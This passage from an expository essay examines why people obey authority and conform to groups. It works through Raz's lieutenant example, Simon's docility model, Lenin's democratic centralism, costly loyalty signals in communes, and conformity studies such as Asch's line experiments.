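The encyclopedia describes an objection to this sort of rule: some orders are disastrous, and a person can identify them only by thinking about each case, which the rule was meant to avoid. Raz replies that people should look out for clear mistakes and ignore the rest. Suppose 10 of the 100 orders seemed plainly mistaken to the lieutenant, and he was right about nine of them. If he disobeyed only those ten, he would wrongly disobey one order and wrongly obey the 21 bad orders that did not seem plainly mistaken. He would make 22 mistakes in all, fewer than if he obeyed every order or always followed his own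 judgement. But he can do this only if he keeps noticing what is wrong with orders. If the army had trained him out of this habit, he would obey every order and make 30 mistakes.

The same figures are a problem for a lieutenant who obeys but remains sure that he is right. If the colonel is usually right when they disagree, his order is evidence that the road is better, and the lieutenant should be less confident about the ridge. He is still using his own judgement, because he drew the new conclusion from the colonel's record. But he should still report his first impression, because the colonel may not have seen the ground and would learn nothing from a report that merely agreed with him.

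Obeying while disagreeing makes more sense when an order is needed for coordination. Raz thinks securing coordination is a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. Suppose another company is coming up the valley and will need support. The colonel may have made a poor choice, but once he has sent everyone else by the road, the lieutenant ought to take it too. The lieutenant can consistently believe that the ridge would have been a better plan for everyone and that he should now take the road.

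Raz gives the example of Ann, who must decide by midnight whether to make a complicated investment. She is too tired and upset to trust her judgement, so she turns it down without considering its merits. Raz says that she has a reason not to act on the merits. Himma (2024), one of Raz's many critics, argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that an ordinary balance of reasons explains her decision just as well, and that we never need exclusionary reasons to explain what someone should do. On that view, the order is simply a very heavy reason for taking the road, and a clear mistake is one that outweighs it. The lieutenant would usually behave the same way on either account, so the dispute matters more for the theory of reasons than for how an army operates.

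A more practical worry is that the lieutenant may not be able to tell whether the colonel has authority over him. Raz thinks people must be able to know this, but Placani (2021) doubts that they feasibly can. The lieutenant might learn the colonel's record, but battles are confusing, a plan can succeed by luck, and armies don't usually publicize their commanders' mistakes.

The encyclopedia also discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's case of George, whom the Nazis ask to run a chemical weapons factory. George opposes the Nazis but accepts because his incompetence will slow production. He would serve his own reasons best by trying to follow their instructions, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Defenders of Raz have suggested extra conditions, such as requiring an authority to be trustworthy. The case shows that a person may do better by obeying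 someone who has no right to his obedience. An officer in an unjust war could find his commanders' tactics excellent and still have no duty to carry them out.

### Simon's model of docility

In Raz's account, authorities are supposed to serve the people who obey them. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon describes how a society could take advantage of the same willingness to defer. He starts from the problem that natural selection seems to eliminate altruism, by which he means behaviour that increases other people's expected number of children and reduces one's own. A man who gives away his fortune but has ten children isn't an altruist in this sense.

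Suppose that a share p of a population are altruists. Each altruist gives up c children, and this adds b children to the population, spread among its members at random. If everyone would otherwise have X children, the average altruist and the average selfish person have

F_A = X − c + bp

F_S = X + bp

Altruists and non-altruists benefit equally from altruism, but the altruists always have c fewer children. If altruism is heritable, it therefore dies out.

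Simon changes one assumption. People differ in what he calls docility, a readiness to be taught. Docile people accept much of what others tell them without checking it, and they gain by doing so, because nobody has time to test every useful belief. Most of us avoid hot stoves without having touched one. Docile people therefore have d more children than others. But they also accept instructions to make sacrifices, because they often can't tell these from instructions that benefit them. The equations become

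F_A = X + d − c + b(c)p

F_S = X + b(c)p

where b(c) means that the benefit to the population depends on how much sacrifice it asks for. The difference between the two is d − c. Docile people have more children than others as long as d is greater than c, and their share of the population then grows. Simon compares the sacrifice to a tax on the benefits of being teachable.

In this example, X is 2, d is 0.5, and half the population is docile. A moderate society asks each docile person to give up 0.2 children, which produces 0.6 children for the population. A demanding society asks each docile person to give up 0.6, which produces 1.2.

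| | Moderate (c = 0.2) | Demanding (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Children per docile person | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Children per other person | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Average for the population | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| Docile share of the next generation | 53% | 49% |

The demanding society grows faster at first, but it uses up the docile people it depends on. Simon concludes that a society does best in the long run by asking for little while docile people are rare and for more as they become common.

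If people could tell exactly which instructions would leave them with fewer children, they could ignore those and accept the useful ones. In the moderate society, a rare person with this ability would have 2.8 children, more than anyone else. Such people would become more common, and the sacrifices would stop. Everyone would then have 2.5 children, fewer than the 2.9 in a population made up entirely of docile altruists.

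Simon thinks this doesn't happen because people are poor at telling the difference, and because checking every instruction would waste much of what they gain from being teachable. We can add this to his model by supposing that checking reduces a person's number of children by e. Someone who checks then has X + d − e + b(c)p children, and does better than a docile person only if e is less than c. So the sacrifice a society demands can't exceed either d, the benefit of being teachable, or e, the loss from checking. If checking became easier, society could demand less. Guilt, shame and punishment, which Simon includes in his account, might still persuade people to make sacrifices knowingly.

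A group has a clearer motive to discourage its members from thinking under this argument than under any of the earlier ones. But Simon argues only that this is possible, and doesn't measure d or c in any real society. *Simon's Selection Theory* examines his assumption that social organisations know better than individuals. If a society taught its members mostly useless things, d would be small and the society could ask for very little in return. Gintis (2004) develops a related model in which people make social norms their own, and norms that harm the people who follow them "hitchhike" on this generally useful tendency.

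The model also requires less ignorance than it first appears to. Docile people fail to notice what they will lose by following an instruction, but they may be excellent judges of how to carry it out. For example, someone who has never asked why her village expects her to help build boats can still know more about boats than the people who taught her.

### Soldiers who agree in advance

Soldiers ordered to advance under fire usually know that they are the ones who may be killed. An army can't rely on them to overlook the danger, so it has to get them to obey in some other way.

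Members of a group who think for themselves might agree beforehand to obey an authority even when they disagree with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, describes such an agreement in his LessWrong post "Bayesians vs. Barbarians" (2009). He imagines a war between people who reason well and people who don't, in which the rational citizens bind themselves to obey.

Suppose barbarians will kill 200 of a city's 1,000 citizens if they conquer it. An army of 100 citizens could defeat them but would lose ten soldiers. If the citizens draw lots to decide who fights, each has a 1 per cent chance of dying in the war, compared with 20 per cent if nobody fights. Each therefore has a selfish reason to accept the lottery.

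After the draw, a soldier has a 10 per cent chance of being killed, and the army would probably win without him. If he cares only about his own survival, he does best by running away while the others stay. The same is true of all 100 soldiers, and if they all run, the city falls. The citizens can foresee this, so before the draw they have reason to agree that the army will punish deserters. They can also agree to obey orders they think mistaken, since, as Hobbes warned, a divided army can lose to a smaller, united one.

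Nobody in this city has to believe anything false or stop thinking. The soldier who wants to run understands his situation well. His interests conflict with the city's, and the agreement penalizes him for acting on them.

Moore says that a vow or an oath can be understood either as creating a new obligation or as a reason to trust a decision one made earlier, when one was better able to judge. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them singing. Similarly, a soldier can take an oath because he expects to be terrified, and a terrified man is a poor judge of whether the battle is lost.

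The comparison with Ulysses also shows where consent becomes less useful. An oath protects a soldier from fear, but the lieutenant may doubt an order because he has just seen that the bridge on the valley road is gone. Neither man knew this when the lieutenant took his oath or when the colonel gave the order. If the lieutenant obeys anyway, he carries out an order that the colonel would have changed had he known about the bridge. An agreement to obey therefore works best when soldiers can report what they see and when their commanders have told them what the attack is meant to achieve. Many modern armies follow this principle through mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and leaves subordinates to decide how to reach it.

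Consent also has limits, which depend on the order's purpose. The English philosopher John Locke held that people cannot consent to a power that may deliberately destroy or enslave them. But he thought a sergeant could order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, though not to hand over a penny. The soldier has agreed to risk his life to defend his country, and the sergeant's authority doesn't extend beyond that purpose. Many countries now require soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as orders to shoot prisoners. This rule resembles Raz's exception for clear mistakes, and soldiers can't apply it if they no longer judge their orders.

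Many soldiers have never really agreed to obey. David Hume compared citizens who stay in the country of their birth to a man carried on board a ship against his will. Staying aboard rather than jumping into the sea doesn't mean he has accepted the captain's authority. Conscripts are in much the same position. One reply is that people can bind themselves even when the alternative is terrible, as soldiers do when they promise to surrender in return for their lives. But those soldiers did make a promise, while a conscript may have taken his oath only because he would otherwise have gone to prison. Wolff rejects even willing consent, because someone who promises to obey has promised not to decide for himself.

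Real soldiers do not seem to rely on consent alone. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz concluded in 1948 that German soldiers in the Second World War kept fighting mainly out of loyalty to the small group of men around them, and that Nazi ideology mattered much less to most of them. The historian Omer Bartov later objected that units on the Eastern Front lost men too quickly for such groups to last, and gave more weight to indoctrination and brutal discipline.

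The disagreement matters here because only one of these causes, indoctrination, works by distorting a soldier's judgement. Loyalty to comrades changes what he wants, so that running away no longer seems in his interest. Discipline leaves his wants and opinions alone but makes him afraid to act on them. If Shils and Janowitz are right, an army can hold together under terrible pressure without much indoctrination. At least one army that held together used a great deal of it, if Bartov is right, though that doesn't show that the army would have collapsed otherwise.

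### Free discussion and united action

A political party has more time to discuss its decisions than an army under fire, so it might allow members to argue freely as long as they act together afterwards. In 1906, the Russian revolutionary Vladimir Lenin defended such a rule, which he called democratic centralism.

His party, the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party, had recently held a congress to reunite its two factions, Lenin's Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks. The new Central Committee, which had a Menshevik majority, resolved that members were completely free to express their views in the party press and at party meetings, but should not campaign against the congress's decisions at public meetings.

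Lenin (1906), in *Freedom to Criticise and Unity of Action*, objected to a rule that let members urge the party to defy a decision at party meetings but did not let them give their opinions freely in public. He wanted members to be free to criticise decisions anywhere, within the principles of the party's programme, but not to call for anything that would break the unity of a "definite action", whether at a public meeting, at a party meeting or in the press.

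Lenin's example was elections to the Duma, the Russian parliament. The congress had decided that the party should take part. Before an election was announced, any member could argue that this was a mistake, but during the election no member could call on people to abstain. This restricts only action, or at least attempts to obstruct it. But Lenin added that the party could not tolerate criticism of the decision then either, because it would endanger the campaign.

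The rule therefore restricted speech from the beginning. Lenin wrote in the same article that "criticism is inseparable from agitation", which makes it difficult to permit one and forbid the other. In an election, the party's action is largely persuasion, so a member who says in public that the party shouldn't be standing hinders that action. The lieutenant's private doubts about the valley road do no such damage, though they might if he shared them with his men as they set off.

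How long an action lasts also matters. An election ends on a known date, after which critics can speak again. A civil war or a programme of industrialisation may last for years, and if the party is always engaged in some action, the time for criticism never comes. Lenin admitted that applying his principle would sometimes cause disputes, but he did not say who should settle them. If the leaders do, they can decide that any criticism of themselves is disruptive.

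Lenin's own position in the party may have affected where he drew the line. Bolshevik Tendency's *Party, Faction & "Freedom of Criticism"* (2021), an article by a Marxist group with its own view of this history, describes an all-Bolshevik congress in April 1905 at which Lenin wanted to expel the Mensheviks. Most delegates preferred to let them stay if they accepted the leadership of the Bolshevik majority and submitted to party discipline. A year later the Mensheviks were in charge, and Lenin was defending the right to criticise. Each side seems to have valued this right more when it was in the minority.

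Lenin did propose some protection for minorities. According to the summary in a Spanish edition of his works, *Obras Completas, Tomo 13*, he also wanted the higher bodies to be genuinely elected and accountable to the party. Members who had to carry out a decision they opposed could then hope to replace the people who had made it.

By March 1921 the Bolsheviks, by then the ruling Communist Party, had almost won a civil war, but sailors at the Kronstadt naval base were in revolt. During the revolt, the party's tenth congress ordered all factions to dissolve and threatened to expel members who refused. Members could still criticise policy as individuals but could no longer organise around a shared programme.

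Strictly speaking, this was another restriction on action, since forming a faction is an act, but it removed much of the value of free speech. A member who criticises the leadership on her own may not know how many others agree with her, and she can't put forward rival candidates without organising those who do. The elections meant to make the leaders accountable would then have little effect. In December 1927, after Joseph Stalin had gained control of the party, its fifteenth congress declared that supporting Leon Trotsky's opposition and spreading its views were incompatible with membership. Members of the opposition who wanted to return had to renounce their opinions, so a rule that at first covered members' actions during an election had been extended to their beliefs.

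This is only one case, and civil war and dictatorship could have destroyed free discussion under almost any rules. The party had also banned its rivals, so its critics had no other party to join. The example of courts suggests that requiring people to carry out a decision need not lead to stopping them from criticising it. In many countries, judges publish dissenting opinions alongside the ruling they disagreed with, and officials still carry out the ruling. A dissent does little to obstruct a ruling that the police will enforce anyway, but a campaign for votes may suffer when its own members criticise it.

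British cabinet ministers may argue against a policy in private, but once the cabinet has decided, they must defend it in public. A minister who is unwilling to defend the policy may resign and attack it in Parliament the next day without leaving her party.

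## Beliefs and sacrifices that prove loyalty

Members of the opposition who wanted to rejoin Stalin's party had to renounce their opinions, although the party could not check whether they had really changed their minds. Such a demand can still be useful, because people who publicly give up something they value show that membership matters to them, and a group that depends on its members' efforts has reason to want proof of this.

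Some social scientists explain the odd rules and beliefs of close-knit groups as ways for members to prove their loyalty. If they are right, a group might benefit when its members believe something that no outsider would.

### How a sacrifice keeps free riders out

A commune needs its members to work, but each would have an easier life leaving the work to the others. It wants to admit only committed people, but a free rider can promise to work as readily as anyone. Asking applicants whether crops need water wouldn't identify the free riders, because everyone agrees that they do. The commune needs a test that only committed people will accept.

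The American economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) that wasteful sacrifices and embarrassing rules can prove members' loyalty. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* gives the burnt offerings in Leviticus as an example of the first and the shaved heads of the Hare Krishnas as an example of the second. Iannaccone assumes in his model that members are perfectly rational, and he applies it to fraternities, political parties and families as well as cults.

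Suppose that belonging to a commune is worth 10 a year to each person in it, as long as everyone works. The commune has some pointless rules, such as wearing a grey coat and never drinking coffee. Each rule costs a committed member 1 a year. It costs a free rider 3, because he spends more of his time among outsiders, who laugh at the coat. With n rules, committed people gain by joining if n is less than 10, and free riders lose by joining if 3n is more than 10. Any number of rules from four to nine therefore separates them. Four is the best choice, since a free rider would then pay 12 to gain 10, while a committed member pays 4 and keeps 6. (A free rider also saves himself the work, so the commune might need another rule or two.)

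The rules are a pure loss to the people who keep them, so they make sense only if they exclude many free riders. If half the members were free riders and membership were worth only 5 as a result, committed members would do better with the four rules, but if only one member in five were a free rider and membership were still worth 8, they would do better to tolerate the free riders and have no rules.

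The test works only because the rules burden the two types by different amounts. If each rule were a burden of 3 for everyone, three rules would deter nobody and four would deter everybody. The difference can arise without any difference in belief, since committed members may have fewer friends outside or plan to stay longer. An entrance fee of 20 is worth it for someone who will stay ten years, but not for someone who wants free meals until spring.

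The same rules also affect people after they join. A man with a shaved head may struggle to get a job in a bank, so he has less to gain by spending his time outside the group. This reduces the conflict between his interests and the group's without changing how he reasons.

Iannaccone's theory is meant for groups that can't easily observe what their members contribute. Such a group may demand a sacrifice instead of more work because a sacrifice is easier to check. Everyone can see whether a woman is wearing the coat, but it is harder to tell whether she is doing her best in the fields.

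Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2010), in *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs*, tested the theory on students who played anonymously and had no shared creed. Each member of a group of four divided ten tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned its owner one experimental dollar, and a token in the group account earned each of the four members 0.40, or 1.60 in all. The group earned the most if everyone contributed all their tokens, but each member could earn more by keeping their own.

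The experimenters then let each player choose a sacrifice, which cut the earnings from their private tokens by between 5 and 45 per cent, and grouped players who had chosen similar cuts. Nobody received the lost money. Even after the largest cut, a token earned a player 0.55 if kept and only 0.40 if given to the group, so a selfish player still had no reason to contribute.

In the first round with this choice, students who chose high-sacrifice groups contributed 7 of their 10 tokens on average, compared with about 2 in the groups with the smallest sacrifice. Players whom the experimenters randomly assigned to high-sacrifice groups contributed only about 4, which suggests that much of the difference came from who had chosen to join. In some sessions the students first played an ordinary round, in which 12 of them behaved as free riders. None of those 12 later chose more than the minimum sacrifice,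 but 25 of the other 48 did.

Only 12 people in that first round were in high-sacrifice groups they had chosen themselves, so the averages are rough. Still, the experiment shows that a useless sacrifice can bring cooperative people together even when no beliefs are involved.

### Does a member have to believe it?

In *Coalitional Instincts*, the American evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2017) applies similar reasoning to beliefs. People who want to belong to a coalition have to show that they favour it over its rivals. Stating a practical truth can't show this, because any honest person might do the same. An exaggerated or very unusual claim is more useful. Tooby's examples include conspiracy theories and the doctrine that God is three persons but also one person. He thinks people have evolved to enjoy thinking and saying things that flatter their own group.

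Unlike a shaved head, though, a belief is invisible, so other members can observe only that someone professes it. If outsiders think less of anyone who professes it, a liar loses as much of their respect as a believer does. Professing it can still sort people by how much they need outsiders' respect, but it won't distinguish believers from liars unless lying is difficult. Lying may be difficult in a commune, because a liar has to keep up the pretence at every meal.

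The signalling argument therefore requires a visible sacrifice that is harder on free riders. A public profession of belief or a haircut can serve as that sacrifice. The argument does not require members to hold an irrational belief, though such a belief may help in practice by making the sacrifice easier to bear.

The anthropologist Richard Sosis develops this possibility in *Why aren't we all hutterites?* (2003), named after a Christian people who farm together and share almost all their property. He asks how people bring themselves to perform burdensome rituals whose benefits come much later, and why religions also require rituals that nobody else sees. A prayer said alone can't prove anything to other members, but if it strengthens the faith of the person praying, public rituals may seem less of a burden to her. In the commune example, faith could be why a rule's burden on her is 1 instead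 of 3.

A group that works this way has a motive to encourage beliefs without much regard to whether they are true. The harm depends on what the beliefs are about. Tooby observes that members of a party united by supernatural beliefs can change their minds about economics or climate without seeming disloyal. People united by a scientific claim have more trouble responding to new evidence, because anyone who revises the claim may look like a traitor. For example, a commune that tests loyalty by belief in the Trinity can still argue freely about when to plant beans, but it may go hungry if the test is belief in a theory about growing them.

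### Communes that lasted

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Eric Bressler compared how long 83 nineteenth-century American communes survived with how many demands each made of its members. These demands included taboos on food and drink and restrictions on possessions, sex and contact with outsiders.

The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but the number of demands had no clear relation to how long secular communes lasted.

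Only the first of these results fits the signalling theory. Under that theory, a ban on alcohol should deter free riders whether or not members believe God ordered it. Drawing on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, Sosis has suggested that religious rules are more effective because they rest on sacred claims that nobody can test. Members of a secular commune can ask whether a ban on meat is worth keeping, and may decide that it isn't.

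If that is the reason, religious communes benefited from their members' reluctance to question something, which is closer to a loss of judgement than anything in Iannaccone's model. But the study can't establish this, because religious communes also differed from secular ones in their leadership and in the people they attracted. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a commune that survived for fifty years had more time to make rules and leave records of them than one that failed in its second year.

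Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes, of which 85 closed between 1995 and 2000. Eighty-six per cent of the religious communes survived those five years, compared with 78 per cent of the others. But when the researchers took account of size, age, ownership of land and several other factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Larger communes, older communes and those that owned their land were more likely to survive.

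Charging a fee to join and requiring members to share their income also had no significant effect. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only 233 communes had complete data. A joining fee was associated with double the odds of survival, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from chance. Income sharing was associated with lower odds. The directory Bader and colleagues used also left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most demanding communities.

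Field experiments on Israeli kibbutzim come closer to separating practice from belief. *Does It Pay To Pray?* (2007), by Bradley Ruffle and Sosis, compares how well members of religious and secular kibbutzim cooperated with one another. Religious men, who perform most of the collective ritual in Orthodox Judaism, were more cooperative than religious women or secular members of either sex. The women presumably held much the same beliefs as the men, so praying together seems to matter more than believing. But Ruffle and Sosis acknowledge that men who are already more cooperative may be more willing to pray.

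### When the test of loyalty is a fact

Members of rival political parties today are more likely to disagree about guns or the climate than about religious doctrines such as the Trinity. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often reason about such political questions in a way that protects their standing among those they care about. He calls this identity-protective cognition.

Kahan argues that a belief can benefit each person who holds it but harm everybody when many people hold it. An ordinary voter's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but he could lose his friends if he disagrees with them about it. It may therefore be in his interest to believe whatever they believe. If millions of voters do the same, their country may adopt a disastrous policy and all of them will suffer. Kahan compares this to a common pasture that farmers ruin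 because each gains by adding another cow.

In an experiment first reported in 2013, Kahan and three colleagues asked about 1,100 Americans to interpret a table of results. In one version, the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75 per cent of those who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who didn't, so these results are evidence against the cream. Many people conclude that it works because they notice that 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same kind of table, but labelled to show whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

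People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun question, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was wider among them than among people who were bad with numbers. Kahan concluded that they used their skill selectively, working through the figures only when the obvious answer was unwelcome. If so, teaching people to reason better would not bring their views closer together.

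That last finding has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, again found that politics affected people's answers, but not that it affected numerate people more. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the table before answering, the numerate ones were more likely than others to choose the correct one, even if it contradicted their beliefs. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported their result in their title, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

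Critics have also questioned whether identity explains the bias at all. Left-wing and right-wing people start with different beliefs about gun control, perhaps because they have read different newspapers. Anyone may reasonably look harder at a result that contradicts what they already believe, just as people weigh themselves again when the number surprises them. Kahan's experiment did not separate loyalty from these prior beliefs, so it cannot show that loyalty causes the bias.

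Partisans may sometimes give their party's answer to a factual question without believing it. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about facts. At least some participants apparently knew or suspected that their party's answer was wrong, but gave it anyway when they weren't paid to be correct.

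Kahan's broader argument remains plausible even if his best-known experiment doesn't support it. But it identifies a drawback of using factual claims as signs of loyalty, and gives no reason to think a group needs to use them that way. Members of a party could show their loyalty by wearing a badge or giving up their Saturdays to deliver leaflets, without believing anything false about the climate.

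### Working for admiration

The American writer Kevin Simler thinks that people can cooperate for entirely selfish reasons, and without believing anything strange. In *Minimum Viable Superorganism*, an essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, he looks for the simplest arrangement that would bring this about. (He uses "superorganism" loosely, for any group that works towards a shared goal, including law firms and football teams.)

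His example is a group of 100 neighbours who want a fence to keep out wild animals. Suppose the fence takes 200 days of work and is worth five days of work to each neighbour, or 500 days in total. A neighbour who works for one day contributes only 1/200 of the fence, which is worth about 12 minutes of an eight-hour day to him, so he would rather stay at home, and so would everyone else.

A government could make the neighbours work, but its officials would first have to cooperate with one another, which was the neighbours' original problem. One very strong man could also force them to work, but Simler expects he would profit more by robbing them.

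Simler's solution is for people to admire those who help the group, so that the neighbour builds the fence for the status he will earn. This seems to move the problem elsewhere, because people also give something up to show admiration. Each of them could save money by letting the others buy the neighbour a drink. Simler replies that people buy the drink for their own benefit, hoping to befriend someone who has shown that he is worth having as an ally.

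Earning prestige resembles sending a costly signal, since the neighbour gives up his time and shows what kind of person he is, but his work also produces a fence. A group that can see who does useful work has little need for pointless sacrifices as proof of loyalty.

The neighbours' judgement matters because they have to know whether he has built a good fence or only talked about it a lot. Simler says that work which only appears to advance a group's goals can earn status too. A group that admires its most zealous speakers will encourage the exaggerated claims that Tooby describes. Simler's account explains why selfish people might work together, but what they work at depends on what the rest of the group admires.

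### A group that only objects

Even people who share a goal and reason well can be bad at working together. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), Yudkowsky describes an online appeal he once ran for a nonprofit whose supporters included many atheists, programmers and science-fiction fans. Several people replied on the mailing lists with reasons for not donating. Others donated, and some sent enthusiastic private notes, but none of them said so there, so each donor saw no sign that anyone else had given.

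Yudkowsky contrasts this with his childhood synagogue, where members called out their pledges from their seats and anyone with an objection raised it at another time. He thinks his own community had made disagreement a way of appearing clever and had come to find open agreement embarrassing. In his view this is a failure of rationality and not an excess of it, because people who express only their objections give one another a false picture of what the group thinks. (People who hide their doubts create the opposite false picture.)

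He also describes how a group can become more united without anyone changing their mind, because the members with the strongest doubts leave. A sect whose members all believe the same thing may therefore have selected them rather than persuaded them, much as demanding rules select people who are willing to keep them.

Yudkowsky argues that knowing more should never make a group do worse, since its members could always act as they would have if they hadn't known. This is true of one person but not always of a group. The citizens who drew lots could all agree to it only because they didn't know the result. If they had known, the unlucky ones might have refused, without anyone reasoning badly. His argument is more convincing when the members want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it.

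His evidence is a single fundraising appeal, and the organisation might have raised little more if its donors had spoken up. But the appeal suggests that a group can have committed members and still fail to benefit from their example. The donors, one of whom chose to give exactly $111.11, had already made a real sacrifice and only needed to mention it on the list.

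## Pressure to conform and its cost to the group

Donors to Yudkowsky's fundraising appeal kept quiet on its mailing lists, so anyone judging by the lists would have underestimated its support. In other groups the doubters keep quiet, and everyone overestimates how much the members agree. Psychologists have measured how readily people go along with a group since the 1950s, and economists have worked out some of the harm this can do.

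### What makes people act as a group

Kesebir's review lists five features that human groups share with beehives. Members communicate, have ways of acting as one, vary little in the traits they inherit, share a common fate, and settle conflicts of interest in the group's favour. *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) gives human examples. People are much less closely related than worker bees, but they absorb the same language, skills and norms from those around them. War gives them a common fate, and the fear of shame or exclusion deters cheats.

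A common fate and the punishment of cheats change members' incentives but leave them free to think what they like. *Moral Action as Cheater Suppression in Human Superorganisms* (Aunger, 2017) explains the cohesion of large societies almost entirely through such incentives. Cultural similarity and unity of action threaten judgement more, because people achieve them partly by believing what others believe and deferring to authority.

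Kesebir argues that these capacities become active when people identify with a group, making it part of their idea of who they are, and that threats to the group are a key trigger. In one experiment she cites, psychology students conformed 58 per cent of the time to other psychology students and only 8 per cent of the time to students of ancient history. Her example of a threat is the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 to 90 per cent within the month. That rise can't show that Americans had stopped judging their president, because they now had his response to the attacks to judge.

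Haidt proposes that people have a "hive switch" that lets them temporarily serve a group as ants do. According to his hive hypothesis, people find it deeply satisfying to lose themselves in something larger. Moving in time with others is supposed to be one way to flip the switch. Kesebir quotes the historian William McNeill, who remembered that military drill gave him "a strange sense of personal enlargement".

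Experimenters test the effects of synchrony by having some people walk or chant in time with one another while others walk or chant out of time. Rennung and Göritz combined 60 such experiments in 2016 and found a medium effect, conventionally about half a standard deviation, on how kindly people felt and behaved towards one another. They also found signs that the experimenters' expectations had influenced the results. Davis, Taylor and Cohen (2015) found in *Social Bonds and Exercise* that rowers who exercised in time with one another were no more cooperative afterwards than rowers who didn't, but that rowers who exercised harder were more cooperative.

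In 2022, Atwood, Schachner and Mehr asked people who had not moved in time with anybody what they thought synchrony would do. The guesses matched the published findings, including the cases where researchers had found no effect. This raises a more basic doubt, that participants in the original experiments may have behaved as they thought they were supposed to.

If synchrony does bind people together, it may also make them less willing to disagree. In *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony* (Gelfand, Caluori and colleagues, 2020), 80 small groups chanted for six minutes, either the same words or different ones, and then chose between companies. One member of each group had fuller information than the rest. After chanting the same words, 45 per cent of these members shared what they knew, compared with 79 per cent after chanting different words. Those who had chanted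 the same words also repeated their arguments less often. In a separate experiment, groups that had walked around campus in step wrote less creative stories than groups that had walked at their own pace.

The better-informed members kept their information to themselves, so their groups decided without it. Nothing suggests that chanting made them misread the information.

Some people feel at one with a group for years, which the psychologists William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues call identity fusion. They show people pictures of two circles, one for the self and one for the group, and count them as fused if they choose the picture in which the self circle lies wholly inside the group circle. In a 2010 experiment, 75 per cent of fused Spaniards said they would jump to their deaths in front of a runaway trolley to save five other Spaniards, compared with 24 per cent of the rest.

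People can easily claim to be brave in a questionnaire, so Whitehouse and colleagues questioned Libyans who had fought against Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2011. When they had to choose, nearly half of the frontline fighters said they felt more at one with their battalion than with their families, compared with just over a quarter of those who had provided support behind the lines. Danger may have produced these bonds, or men who already felt them may have volunteered for the front. Swann and his colleagues describe people fused with a group in this way as still having a strong sense of being individuals and acting for the group on their own initiative.

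### Asch's lines

The American psychologist Solomon Asch devised the best-known test of conformity in the early 1950s. A student joined a group of about seven others, and the experimenter showed them one line and three others of different lengths. Each person in turn said aloud which of the three was as long as the first. The others were all working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn came. People who did the task alone hardly ever made a mistake.

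Asch's 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists retell their classic studies, points out that they usually emphasise the three quarters of students who conformed at least once. About two thirds of the answers given under pressure were independent, and about a quarter of the students never conformed.

One or two people giving the wrong answer had little effect, and three had nearly as much as a larger group. Unanimity mattered more. When Asch added one ally who answered correctly, students went wrong only about a quarter as often. Their errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the ally chose a line that was even further off than the majority's choice. But if the ally answered correctly at first and joined the majority halfway through, the students' errors rose again. The ally seems to have helped mostly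 by showing that it was possible to disagree.

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. People conformed 29 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 0 to 60 per cent between experiments. The average was 25 per cent in close repetitions of Asch's procedure. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people tend to put the group before the individual. In the American experiments, people conformed less when the majority belonged to a group other than their own.

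Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people recruited on a Swiss university campus. When five assistants answered incorrectly, participants gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time, close to Asch's result. The rate varied from 10 per cent in one round to 47 per cent in another, and was generally higher when the lines were nearly the same length.

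Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions. The assistants all answered yes in some sessions and no in others. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants said yes if the assistants had said yes, and 29 per cent did if the assistants had said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. If a fixed share of participants always repeated the group's answer and the rest answered sincerely, the gap would equal that share, so people conformed about as much on politics as on the length of a line. But the questions were fairly general, and many participants may never have thought about them before.

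### Saying it and believing it

A student who goes along with the group and names the wrong line may have come to believe it is the right one, or he may privately disagree and only want to avoid standing out. Either way, the rest of the group loses his independent judgement.

Some of Franzen and Mader's participants earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for unpaid participants. Payment doesn't improve eyesight, so some of those who conformed without it must have been able to give the right answer. Similarly, American partisans gave more accurate answers when Bullock and colleagues paid them. A franc was too small a payment to show whether everyone else who conformed believed what they said.

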